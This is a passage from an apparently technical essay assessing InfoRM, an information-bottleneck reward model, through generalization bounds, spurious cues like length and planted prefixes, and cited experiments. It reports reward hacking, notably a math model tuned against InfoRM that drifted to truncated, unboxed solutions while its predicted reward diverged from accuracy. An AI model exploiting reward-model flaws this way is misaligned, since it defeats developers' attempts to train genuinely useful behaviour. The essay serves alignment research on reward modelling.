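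Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues did prove that low entropy helps when the features are fixed in advance, but even then it doesn't make rare cases easy to learn. They describe a distribution in which one input has a 99% probability and the other 1% is spread evenly over more than 2⁹⁰ inputs, yet the entropy is only 1 bit. If the labels of the rare inputs follow no pattern, a model could learn only a tiny fraction of them from any realistic dataset.

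Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that takes memorization into account. Without its constants and slowly growing factors, it is

gap ≲ √( [I(X;S|Y) + I(φ;D)] / n ),

where S is the representation, φ the encoder, D the training dataset and n the number of training examples. The term I(X;S|Y) is the one that InfoRM's starting objective penalizes. I(φ;D) measures how much the encoder has absorbed from its particular training examples. In the memorizing reward model, I(X;S|Y) is at most one bit per answer, but I(φ;D) is enormous.

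If the encoder is fixed before training, I(φ;D) is zero, and keeping less information tightens the bound directly. Reward models fall between a fixed encoder and one learned entirely from the training data, because they start from a pretrained language model and adapt it to the comparisons. Pretraining should lower I(φ;D), but InfoRM does not penalize it.

The full bound also includes a term for the randomness of the representation, which is zero for a deterministic encoder and small if the noise is small. InfoRM's noise is not small, because a dimension that carries no information has a standard deviation of 1. Rounded to two decimal places, 128 such dimensions contain about 1,100 bits of randomness. The bound therefore supports InfoRM less than its main terms suggest.

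Kawaguchi and colleagues also tested their theory on 540 image classifiers. The information kept in the representation, measured at the layer where it was lowest, had a correlation of 0.71 with the generalization gap. Adding an estimate of I(φ;D) raised the correlation to 0.85. In 216 smaller networks trained on an artificial task, the correlation was 0.38 without the estimate and 0.41 with it. The networks differed in design and training settings, which may have affected both the information and the gap, so these correlations don't show that reducing the information would reduce the gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the information as one way to improve generalization, but not a necessary one.

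*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives a newer bound that also depends on what the model has absorbed from its training data. It measures this by how well someone who knew the weights could tell training examples from new ones using their representations at a given layer. Telling them apart never gets easier at deeper layers, so a deeper layer can give a tighter bound. But an encoder that memorizes its training data could make them easy to tell apart even with a one-bit representation, so the bound doesn't show that compression alone guarantees good generalization.

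### The bound in InfoRM's appendix

Miao and colleagues offer a bound of their own in support of InfoRM. They take it from *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning* (2022), a paper on estimating a camera's motion, where it reads

E[R(Θ) − R_T(Θ)] ≤ e^(−(L/2)·ln(1/η)) · √( (2σ²/n)·I(X;S) ).

The InfoRM paper prints log I(X,S) instead of I(X;S). This looks like a copying error, because with the log the bound would be undefined whenever the information was below one unit.

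| Term | Meaning | Relevance to InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| R(Θ) − R_T(Θ) | Average loss on new data minus average loss on the training data | The new data must come from the training distribution |
| n | Number of training examples | Unaffected by the penalty |
| σ | How widely the loss can vary; half its range if it is bounded | The Bradley–Terry loss is bounded only if the score differences are |
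| L and η | Number of layers that lose information, and a factor below 1 for how much passes through each | Miao and colleagues do not estimate either |
| I(X;S) | Information the representation keeps about the input | The quantity that the penalty is meant to reduce |

The exponential factor equals η^(L/2). With 32 layers and η at 0.9, it would shrink the bound to about a fifth. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Tao, 2018) derives the factor by assuming that every counted layer loses information, as convolutional and pooling layers in image networks do. Reward models are usually transformers, in which each layer adds its result to its input and may lose very little information. In any case, a standard reward model built on the same language model would have nearly the same factor, so it can't explain an advantage for InfoRM.

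The main difficulty is with I(X;S). In the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved, this place belongs to the mutual information between the training dataset and the learned weights, which rises when a model memorizes. *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning* replaces it with I(X;S) by assuming that the prediction is a one-to-one function of the input and the weights. Its lemma then gives

I(X;S) ≥ I(X;Θ) + H(X|Θ),

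where Θ stands for the weights. By the definition of mutual information, the right-hand side equals H(X), the entire entropy of the input. But a representation can't contain more information about the input than that, so I(X;S) must equal H(X). Under the theorem's own assumption, then, the representation can't be compressed at all.

The paper says that the assumption can be conservative and suggests that it may hold approximately when there are many possible predictions. InfoRM still violates it, because the noise that keeps the mutual information finite can also give the same answer different scores. The theorem therefore does not apply to InfoRM.

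Without the assumption, the inequality can fail badly. For example, an encoder might memorize the labels of 20,000 training examples in a balanced yes-or-no task. Its representation holds at most 1 bit, so if the loss is the error rate, the formula gives a maximum gap of at most 0.4 percentage points, even before the depth factor lowers that limit. If the model guesses on new examples, the actual gap is about 50 points.

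### A small gap on familiar data

Even a valid bound of this kind wouldn't resolve either of the main worries about reward models. A small gap doesn't imply a small error, as Zhang and colleagues point out. As a network loses information, its gap can shrink to zero while its predictions become no better than guesses. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69 on both training and new comparisons, so its gap is zero. A model that ignores warnings about drug interactions makes the same mistake on old and new prompts. Ignoring the warnings doesn't widen the gap, so a bound on the gap doesn't protect rare values.

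A model that relies on a spurious cue can also have almost no generalization gap. A reward model that scored only length would be right about as often on new comparisons from the same source as on its training data. The harm begins when reinforcement learning changes the answers being scored. Miao and colleagues say that a reward model must cope with "constantly evolving sample distributions" during reinforcement learning, but the expected loss in their theorem is an average over one fixed distribution.

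Suppose a certain kind of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs, and the reward model overrates it by one point. Because these answers are so rare, the error barely affects the average loss on familiar data. But with a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of such an answer by about 22,000, as calculated earlier. If all other answers score equally, the overrated kind then makes up nearly 70% of the tuned model's output.

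On new comparisons like the training data, which the bound covers, the 2024 version of InfoRM was barely more accurate than the standard model. The gap between its training and test performance may have been smaller if it also fitted the training data less closely, but this would have brought almost no practical benefit. InfoRM gained more on TruthfulQA, which the theorem doesn't cover because it differs from the training data. Compression may have contributed to that gain, but explaining this theoretically would require assumptions about which correlations hold on the new data.

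## Whether compression can tell a cause from a correlate

Predicting how a reward model will do on unfamiliar answers requires assumptions about which features cause the label and which only accompany it. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) analyzes the bottleneck under such assumptions, both alone and combined with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which keeps only features whose best weight is the same in every environment. In this theory, compression removes a misleading feature when the genuine features contain all the information the input has about the label. Otherwise, it can keep the misleading feature and drop the genuine ones.

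### Full and partial information

A feature is stable if it predicts the label in the same way in every environment. Stable features are usually causes of the label. They are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and partially informative otherwise.

Two versions of the coloured-digits task show the difference. In one, the label is the digit and each digit has a usual colour, so the colour adds nothing for a model that can read the digit. In the other, the experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random and then choose each colour to match the resulting label, so the colour contains information about the flips that the digit's shape does not.

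Ahuja and colleagues' simplest example of full information has two yes-or-no features, which can stand for an animal's shape and the background of the photograph. The shape determines whether the label is "cow" or "camel", and the background matches the shape with probability p, say 90%. Each feature has an entropy of 1 bit, and together they have 1.47 bits. Shape alone predicts the label perfectly, as do both features together, but background alone gives 10% errors. Shape alone is therefore the lowest-entropy representation that makes no errors, and compression selects it without comparing environments.

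Nothing in ordinary training makes it stop there. Any classifier that gives the shape more weight than the background makes no errors on these data. When the loss is the error rate, all such classifiers also meet IRM's condition, however many environments there are. They make errors only when the background takes more extreme values than in training. For example, if the background has half the weight of the shape, a background signal three times as strong as usual will outweigh the shape. Reinforcement learning can create this situation by producing answers much longer than any in the training comparisons.

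In the example where compression fails, the label records whether two independent coin tosses differ, but some share of the labels are then flipped. A third feature copies the final label with an error rate that varies between environments but stays below that share. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. The two tosses then have 2 bits of entropy and provide 0.28 bits about the label, while the copy has 1 bit of entropy and provides 0.53. The bottleneck therefore favours the copy. A network could compute whether the tosses differ before compressing, which would leave 1 bit of entropy, but the bottleneck would still favour the copy because it predicts the label better. IRM rejects the copy because its error rate varies between environments.

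Some problems need both IRM and compression. If one misleading feature copies the cause and another copies the label, IRM can exclude only the copy of the label, and compression then removes the copy of the cause.

### What the theorem assumes

Ahuja and colleagues combine IRM with compression in a method called IB-IRM. It selects the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy among those that satisfy IRM's condition and keep the average loss below a chosen threshold. Their Theorem 4 compares IB-IRM with ordinary training, IRM alone and compression alone, assuming throughout that the input is an invertible linear mixture of stable and spurious features.

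| | Full information | Partial information |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Linear classification | Linear regression |
| Source of the label | The side of a plane on which the stable features lie, with a fixed error rate below one half | A weighted sum of the stable features, plus noise |
| Spurious features | A linear function of the stable features, plus bounded noise | Correlated with the noise in the label in at least one environment |
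| Other conditions | Stable features are bounded, leave a gap between the classes and take no new values in new environments | More than 2d suitably varied environments, where d is the dimension of the input |
| Methods that succeed | Compression alone; IB-IRM | IRM; IB-IRM |
| Methods that fail | Ordinary training; IRM | Ordinary training; compression alone |

Ahuja and colleagues prove that if stable features can take values absent from the training data, no algorithm can guarantee success in the classification problem, because several dividing planes fit that data equally well but disagree elsewhere. A language model under reinforcement learning may well produce such new values by writing answers whose quality is unlike that of any answer in the comparisons.

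The theorem also gives accuracy priority over compression. In the full-information case, the threshold equals the unavoidable error rate, so the method can discard only information that isn't needed for accuracy. InfoRM instead trades accuracy off against the penalty, so a large enough penalty weight β will also remove useful features.

The experiments mostly follow the theory. The table shows results on three standard linear tests with three environments. The figures for Example 1 are squared errors because it is a regression problem, and the rest are error rates.

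| Test | Information | Ordinary training | Compression alone | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Partial | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 |
| Example 2 | Full | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | Partial | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Compression solves Example 2, a version of the cow-and-camel problem, but makes little difference on the other two examples. With six environments, compression alone still reaches an error of 0.02 on Example 2, while the error of the combined method, IB-IRM, rises to 0.43. In practice, then, combining the two methods doesn't reliably preserve the strengths of both.

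On the coloured digits, compression alone raised accuracy from 60% to 72% in the full-information version. In the partial version it raised accuracy from 17% to 50%, no better than guessing on that yes-or-no task, while IRM reached 67%. The partial-version results depended on tuning the penalties with data from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned them on data like the training data, all four methods scored below 20%. A developer who picks β by accuracy on familiar comparisons could face the same problem.

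Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, found some further support for the combination. They compared several approximations of IRM by how consistently each model's confidence matched its accuracy across environments, and IB-IRM was the most consistent. They also note that no approximation of IRM generally beats well-tuned ordinary training on new environments.

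### Simpler features that fit just as well

IB-IRM can select a spurious feature even when the stable one determines the label. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) constructs two problems in which this can happen.

In one of them, the label depends on the sign of the stable feature, which equals the spurious feature plus or minus 1. The spurious feature is always −2 in one training environment and always 2 in the other. The stable feature is therefore −3 or −1 in the first and 1 or 3 in the second, so the two features always have the same sign. Compression favours the spurious feature because it never varies within an environment and so has zero entropy there. In a new environment, the spurious feature is always 1 and the stable feature is −1 or 3, so a predictor that relies on the spurious feature is wrong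 half the time.

In the other problem, the stable feature takes six equally likely values and so carries 2.58 bits. The spurious feature takes two values, which match the label perfectly in training, and carries only 1 bit, so compression favors it. When the match reverses in a new environment, every prediction is wrong. A non-linear encoder could reduce the stable feature to its sign, which also carries 1 bit, but compression would then give no reason to choose it over the spurious feature.

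Deng and Jia prove the general version for linear classification. IB-IRM fails if a linear rule on the spurious features separates the training labels perfectly and those features have lower entropy than the stable ones in every environment. Such a rule often exists when the spurious features have more than twice as many dimensions as there are environments. Theorem 4 still holds, but it relies on the assumption that the spurious features are noisy consequences of the stable ones, which rules out both problems. In one of Deng and Jia's synthetic tests with three environments, compression raised the error from 0.18 to 0.50.

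### Quality and length

The same distinction applies to reward models. Suppose each comparison has two binary features: which answer is better (quality) and which is longer (length). The label is the annotator's choice, which is the better answer 80% of the time. In the first case, length matches quality 90% of the time and has no other link to the label. In the second, length matches the label 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of quality. The table gives the information about the label in bits.

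| Information about the label | Length copies quality | Length tracks the label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Length alone | 0.173 | 0.531 |
| Both together | 0.278 | 0.636 |
| Added by length once quality is known | 0 | 0.358 |
| Added by quality once length is known | 0.105 | 0.105 |

A representation limited to one bit keeps quality when length copies quality, but length when length tracks the label. In the first case, a penalty of any size favours dropping length, as in the earlier example of detail and length.

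In the tracking case, the model scores a longer, worse answer above a shorter, better one even with no penalty, because it gives the longer answer a lead of 2.2 points and the better answer a lead of 1.4. A heavier penalty makes this worse. Storing quality alongside length takes another 0.827 bits and lowers the loss by 0.105, so if the representation has to store each feature completely or not at all, quality is worth keeping only for β below 0.127. Between 0.127 and 0.531, the best representation contains only length.

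As before, this assumes that the network judges quality as well as the annotators do. Suppose length is only a correlate of quality, but the network misjudges which answer is better in 20% of comparisons. Its choice then matches the label 68% of the time and provides 0.096 bits about the label, while length provides 0.173. A one-bit representation now keeps length, even though length influenced no annotator. Whether the genuine features are fully informative therefore depends on both how people choose and what the network can extract from the text.

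### Networks favour simple features

Length is easier to compute than quality, which matters because networks tend to learn simple features first and may never learn more complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured this tendency with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs in order to use it. For the simplest feature, a single point separates positive from negative examples, while for more complex features the two alternate in five or seven bands.

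When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect. This was true even with 249 complex features and one simple one. In another test, each image was a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on those alone.

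In the most telling experiment, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% on test data. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the seven-band features and reached 100%. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed examples removed the bias.

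An information penalty doesn't directly address this, because it penalizes the information in the representation, not the computation needed to produce it. A perfect seven-band feature takes only one bit once the network has computed it, so the ideal compressed representation in Shah and colleagues' last experiment would use a complex feature. The networks missed that solution because of how they learn, and adding a penalty to the loss would not necessarily make them find it.

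Later work suggests that the tendency is general, though perhaps not always so extreme. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously define the bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) extends the theory to transformers and reports better generalization when training repeats or rephrases examples with difficult features. In reward models, Fein and colleagues class length as a simple bias that a single direction in the representation can capture. They class sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as a complex bias that is hard to capture this way.

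The amount of training data affects which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which has two parts:

total length = L(model) + N · (bits per label under the model),

where N is the number of examples. L(model) is the length of the model's own description, and it is larger for complex features. In the copying case above, quality saves 0.105 bits per comparison relative to length. If describing a model that judges quality takes 10,000 bits more than describing one that measures length, quality becomes the better choice after about 95,000 comparisons. In the tracking case, length is both simpler and more predictive, so more data would never favour replacing it with quality.

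Marty and colleagues tested the idea on digits with misleading colours and watermarks. Their formula predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would switch between features, and these predictions correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which networks actually switched. More data helped networks stop relying on a misleading colour, but beyond a certain point it also led them to learn complex watermarks that were highly predictive in training but unreliable elsewhere. Their theory treats each model as using one kind of feature, whereas a reward model can combine many. They also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex features, which would let a reward model learn quality from fewer comparisons than a network trained from scratch.

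Description length and an information penalty are different forms of compression. As the dataset grows, description length matters less per example, but an information penalty with a fixed β does not, as the case of rare values showed.

### Which case preference data resemble

Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets labelled by people belong to the full-information case, since people look at the object and ignore the background. They make an exception for blurred images, where labellers may use the background to guess. Similarly, an annotator who can't follow a proof or check a medical claim may let length or a confident tone influence the choice.

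An answer exists before anyone judges it, so its length can't be a consequence of an annotator's choice. But the label can affect length when developers set the label first, for example by asking for a strong answer and a weak one and marking the strong one as preferred. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used answers written to different levels of quality, and the better answer was longer in 99.3% of its original comparisons. If those levels had served as training labels, length would have provided 0.94 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. Human judges chose the better answer only 66.9% of the time.

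A follow-up in the same study examined length more directly. Twelve annotators made 300 judgements on pairs they had seen before, but with a new version of the weaker answer that was longer than the excellent one. The longer versions may also have contained more useful material, so this design can't isolate the effect of length, and the study doesn't claim that it does.

Other studies have the same difficulty. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and language-model judges in 64.9%, but length and content varied together. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides judged quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. On that view, part of the preference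 for length is a legitimate preference for more information.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate five such cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one cue became stronger while the rest of the answer stayed as similar as possible, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per cue. On average, a cue's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The reward models evidently relied on cues that people slightly disliked when shown them in isolation.

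The results differed by cue, however. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, people and reward models mostly agreed about lists, which suggests that formatting does influence human choices. Jargon was only slightly more common in chosen answers, at 54.4%, and on the rewritten pairs the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Jargon therefore looks more like a correlate that the models give too much weight. The raters in this experiment had to justify each choice in writing, so they may have been harder to sway than the people who labelled the training data.

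Preference data thus probably contain both kinds of cue. Compression may remove those that merely accompany quality. But if length sways annotators, it is a cause of the label, even though it does not make an answer better. Quality and length together may then be fully informative, and if length has the same influence everywhere, both count as stable features. Under its other assumptions, Theorem 4 would then guarantee a model that uses length correctly to predict a biased label, and any objective that targets only the label would give no reason to remove length.

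### What comparisons alone cannot settle

Suppose the longer answer wins 75% of the time. Annotators may be swayed by length, or careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and better in ways the reward model can't detect. Padding the shorter answer would change the annotators' choices in the first case but not in the second. Yet the comparisons can look identical in both cases, as in Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

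In causal theory, the two quantities are P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an observed feature, and P(Y|do(X)), the probability of the label when someone intervenes to set the feature. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that observational data alone can't distinguish a model that has learned the first from one that has learned the second. The difference matters in reinforcement learning because training is an intervention that changes the features of answers.

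A hidden common cause is enough to create the problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies data in which users write their own prompts and then judge the answers, so a user's aims may affect both. If people who ask about medicines also tend to be cautious, a model can't separate the effects of topic and caution on their preference for careful answers. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) likewise criticizes the bottleneck for keeping features related to a hidden common cause because they help predict the label.

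*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) replaces the bottleneck's usual measure of information about the label with a measure of how much the label would change if one changed the representation. This removes features linked to the label only by a common cause, but it needs causal knowledge that comparisons don't supply. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) also relies on a causal structure known in advance. Even with the right structure, Simoes and colleagues' measure would keep length if lengthening an answer changes what annotators choose.

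Deng and Jia solve this by collecting new labels. Their method first trains a compressed classifier and identifies the features it uses. It then makes two copies of an example, with those features pushed to opposite extremes and everything else unchanged, and a person labels both. If the labels are the same, the features are spurious, so the method removes them and starts again. Deng and Jia prove that this works in their linear setting even with a single environment, and without assuming that stable features take no new values. On coloured digits, the method reached 60% accuracy, compared with 44% for IB-IRM and 10% for both ordinary training and compression alone.

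To apply the test to reward models, researchers would have annotators judge a short and a padded version of the same answer. If the annotators were indifferent to padding, the test would show that length is spurious, but if padding swayed them, the method would keep length as a genuine cause.

Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this by not asking for new judgements. They took rejected answers, had a language model add jargon, padding or another cue, and kept the label "rejected". Further training on these examples reduced the reward models' average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models hadn't overvalued either cue before this training, so the correction went too far. The labels reflect the developers' view that a cue doesn't improve an answer, and the developers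 must name the cue before they can create the examples.

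## What controlled tests on known cues show

When researchers plant a cue in the training data, they know it is unrelated to quality and can measure how much a reward model relies on it. Two groups have run such tests with InfoRM as a baseline. Li and colleagues compared it with their method DIR, which penalizes information about a named cue. Yang and colleagues compared it with their method CausalRM, which splits the representation into two codes. In both tests, InfoRM relied on the cue less than a standard reward model did. But in Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training against InfoRM made a language model much worse.

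### A flattering prefix

Li and colleagues added the words "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers in HelpSteer3, a public set of human comparisons. They altered 20%, 40% or 80% of the comparisons. In each altered comparison, they put the prefix on the chosen answer with a probability of 70%, 50% or 30%, and otherwise on the rejected one. The prefix is therefore evidence of a good answer at 70%, evidence of a bad one at 30%, and uninformative at 50%.

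They then measured accuracy on natural pairs, which had no prefix, and on adversarial pairs, in which the rejected answer had the prefix. The table gives both figures for five of the nine settings, with natural accuracy first.

| Comparisons altered | Prefix on chosen answer | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 85.2 → 83.1 | 86.0 → 86.6 | 87.5 → 85.1 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4 → 82.6 | 86.3 → 87.2 | 87.4 → 88.6 |
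| 80% | 70% | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3 → 85.3 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 86.2 → 90.3 |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3 → 90.7 | 89.5 → 91.9 | 88.0 → 92.2 |

In the third row, the hardest setting, the standard model and InfoRM are equally accurate on natural pairs, so the prefix probably accounts for InfoRM's 4.3-point lead on adversarial ones. DIR does better still, but it has the advantage of being given the cue. InfoRM beat DIR on adversarial pairs in the mildest of the 70% settings, and on natural pairs in four of the nine settings.

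In the last row, the prefix correctly marks the rejected answer as bad. The standard model's accuracy rises by 8.4 points and InfoRM's by only 2.4, so InfoRM seems less responsive to the prefix whether it is right or wrong. These figures have no error bars, however. DIR's accuracy rises by 4.1 points when the prefix is uninformative, so the gap between natural and adversarial accuracy reflects more than what a model learned from the planted labels.

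InfoRM's results here fit the theory quite well. By the earlier rule, a model keeps a cue with its own dimension only if the cue's squared correlation with the label exceeds the penalty weight β. In the three settings where the prefix favours the chosen answer, the squared correlation between having the prefix and being chosen is about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.11. At its recommended weight of 0.1, InfoRM should drop the prefix in the first two settings and barely keep it in the third. Its accuracy on adversarial pairs falls below its natural accuracy only in the third.

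Li and colleagues also tested a much rarer cue by adding pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting and labelling the formatted one as better. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training data, or about 500 comparisons, and pairs with lists made up 1.4%. The standard model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, while DIR brought both close to 50%. An ordinary reward model can thus learn a consistent preference from very few examples. By the earlier break-even calculation, a stand-alone feature that decides 0.7% of comparisons is worth keeping only when β is below about 0.10. This would therefore have been a good test of InfoRM, but Li and colleagues did not include InfoRM in it.

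### A stronger prefix

Yang and colleagues planted a more predictive cue in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They first tuned the underlying language model on conversations in which 80% of the answers began "Sure, here is the response:". They then trained reward models on comparisons in which 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones had this prefix. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both chosen and rejected answers, so it no longer predicted the label.

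The table compares each model's accuracy with that of the same kind of model trained and tested without the prefix. The last column is an average over four other datasets.

| Reward model | Without prefix | With prefix | Change | Change on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6 | 59.2 | −11.4 | −5.8 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 |

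Yang and colleagues also trained two reward models to avoid a cue specified in advance. One used ODIN, a method that gives the cue a separate reward head, and reached 66.7%. The other used Wang and colleagues' penalty on differences between score distributions and reached 67.1%. InfoRM did about as well without being given the cue. This is some of the best evidence that an information penalty can work without a list of cues.

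The standard model lost more accuracy than reliance on the prefix can explain. If the test prefixes are independent, exactly one answer has the prefix in 42% of pairs, and that answer is the wrong one half the time. A model that always followed the prefix in those pairs would lose about 8.7 points. The standard model lost 11.4, so it must also have become worse at judging content. The prefix may have predicted so many training labels that the model learned less about content, or tuning on the prefix may have damaged the underlying language model.

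### Why InfoRM resisted a predictive cue

The same theory that fits the first test fails on the second. If Yang and colleagues placed the training prefixes independently, only the chosen answer has one in 64% of comparisons and only the rejected answer in 4%. When exactly one answer has the prefix, it is therefore the chosen one 94% of the time. The information about the label is

0.68 × [1 − H(0.94)] = 0.46 bits per comparison,

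where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable.

A model that judges content correctly 70% of the time extracts only 0.12 bits if its confidence is always the same, and at most 0.4 bits if its confidence varies. The squared correlations are 0.36 for the prefix and 0.16 for a content feature with 70% accuracy. A penalty weight of 0.1 should therefore keep the prefix, and a weight between 0.16 and 0.36 would still keep it but drop the content. Yet InfoRM lost much less accuracy than the standard model.

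One possible explanation is that noise in the representation limits how far a strong feature can dominate a weaker one. Without noise, the best Bradley–Terry scores give the prefix a lead of ln 16, or 2.8 points, and better content a lead of 0.85, so the prefix has 3.3 times the weight. If the penalty is heavy enough to make both signals faint, the best mixture gives the prefix only about twice the weight of content. The smaller ratio lets large differences in content outweigh the prefix more often. This would be a benefit of compression, but it would also weaken any other strong feature, including a safety warning that annotators treat as decisive.

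The narrow representation may also help without the penalty. When Yang and colleagues removed the information penalty from the code that determines CausalRM's score, accuracy with the prefix fell by only 0.5 points on the original data, but by 4.1 points on the other datasets. However, CausalRM's penalty weight was only 0.001, a hundredth of InfoRM's, so we can infer little from this test about the effect of InfoRM's penalty.

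Tuning the language model on the prefix could have affected the two architectures differently, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues did no such tuning and InfoRM still resisted their prefix better than the standard model. How to interpret the losses also depends on the test design. If Yang and colleagues added the test prefix to both answers in a pair, its effect would mostly cancel out. The losses would then show how far the prefix had kept each model from learning about content, and InfoRM's advantage would be that it learned more.

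Raising β from zero and checking what the representation still contains, as suggested earlier for length, would help to separate these explanations. If InfoRM resists the prefix equally well at β = 0, the penalty isn't responsible. Researchers could also add the prefix to one answer at a time and compare the change in score with the usual gap between good and bad answers. If noise limits strong features, the change should shrink faster than the gap as β rises.

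The CausalRM paper includes a comparison that resembles part of this experiment. Yang and colleagues report results for a version "without factorization", which has a single code and an information penalty, and they attribute CausalRM's advantage over it to splitting the representation. But this version's results are identical to InfoRM's in every column, and they ran InfoRM with a penalty weight of 0.1. CausalRM and this version therefore differ a hundredfold in penalty weight, as well as in whether the representation is split.

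In a more informative comparison, removing the adversary, which is trained to predict the label from the non-causal code, lowered CausalRM's accuracy with the prefix by 3.3 points. The adversary evidently helps in practice, even though the loss does not directly enable it to keep a predictive cue out of the score.

### The failure on mathematics

Yang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons between solutions to math problems, then used them to tune a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the share of comparisons each reward model ranked correctly, then the share of problems the tuned language model answered correctly.

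| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Final answers, familiar problem sets | Final answers, other problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

The language model trained against InfoRM often wrote truncated solutions or left out the box for the final answer. The scoring program could not read unboxed answers, so formatting caused part of the collapse. But InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from answer accuracy during training, which means InfoRM did not penalize these solutions enough.

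The theory suggests a reason. If nearly every solution in the training comparisons had a boxed answer, the box would not help identify which solution was better. Training would then give the reward model no reason to retain information about the box, and an information penalty would favour discarding whatever the pretrained model had retained. The requirement to box the answer would resemble an extreme case of a rare value, since it matters in every answer but decides almost no comparisons. A standard reward model gets no training signal to reward the box either, but its loss does not favour discarding the information.

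Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reward models' scores depended on the final answer. They replaced correct boxed answers with wrong ones, and wrong ones with correct ones, leaving the rest of each solution unchanged. The standard model's score moved in the right direction in 65.0% and 63.7% of cases respectively, CausalRM's in 86.1% and 86.6%, and InfoRM's in only 29.1% and 27.6%. Random changes would give 50%, so InfoRM's score must often have stayed the same or moved slightly the wrong way. Its average change was in the right direction, but only about half as large as the standard model's.

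This is a serious failure, because the final answer is highly relevant to a solution's correctness. Compression should in principle keep such information, but InfoRM's penalty weight may have been too high. Yang and colleagues used 0.1, a value InfoRM's developers had chosen in dialogue experiments. When they varied CausalRM's own weight on mathematics, accuracy had already declined at 0.01. InfoRM might have done much better with a lower weight, though its architecture differs from CausalRM's. Developers still have reason for caution, because InfoRM's ranking accuracy was only 1.8 points below the standard model's, which was little warning of the collapse.

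InfoRM did no better on length. Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions by length, averaged the normalized scores in each group and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. It was 0.14 for InfoRM, 0.12 for ODIN, 0.09 for the method of Wang and colleagues and 0.03 for CausalRM. The baseline models tended to give longer solutions lower scores, which may have encouraged the truncated ones. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because harder problems need longer solutions and a reward model may be less sure of them. InfoRM's developers had presented shorter answers as evidence of success, but some answers here were short because they were incomplete.

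InfoRM did better on dialogue. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, the chatbot trained against CausalRM beat the one trained against the standard model by 54.8% to 12.1%, and the one trained against InfoRM by 45.5% to 16.9%. This suggests that InfoRM produced a better chatbot than the standard model did. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the CausalRM chatbot beat the standard model's by 55.4% to 16.9% and InfoRM's by 57.6% to 18.7%, so InfoRM's apparent advantage disappeared.

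### Length and general ability

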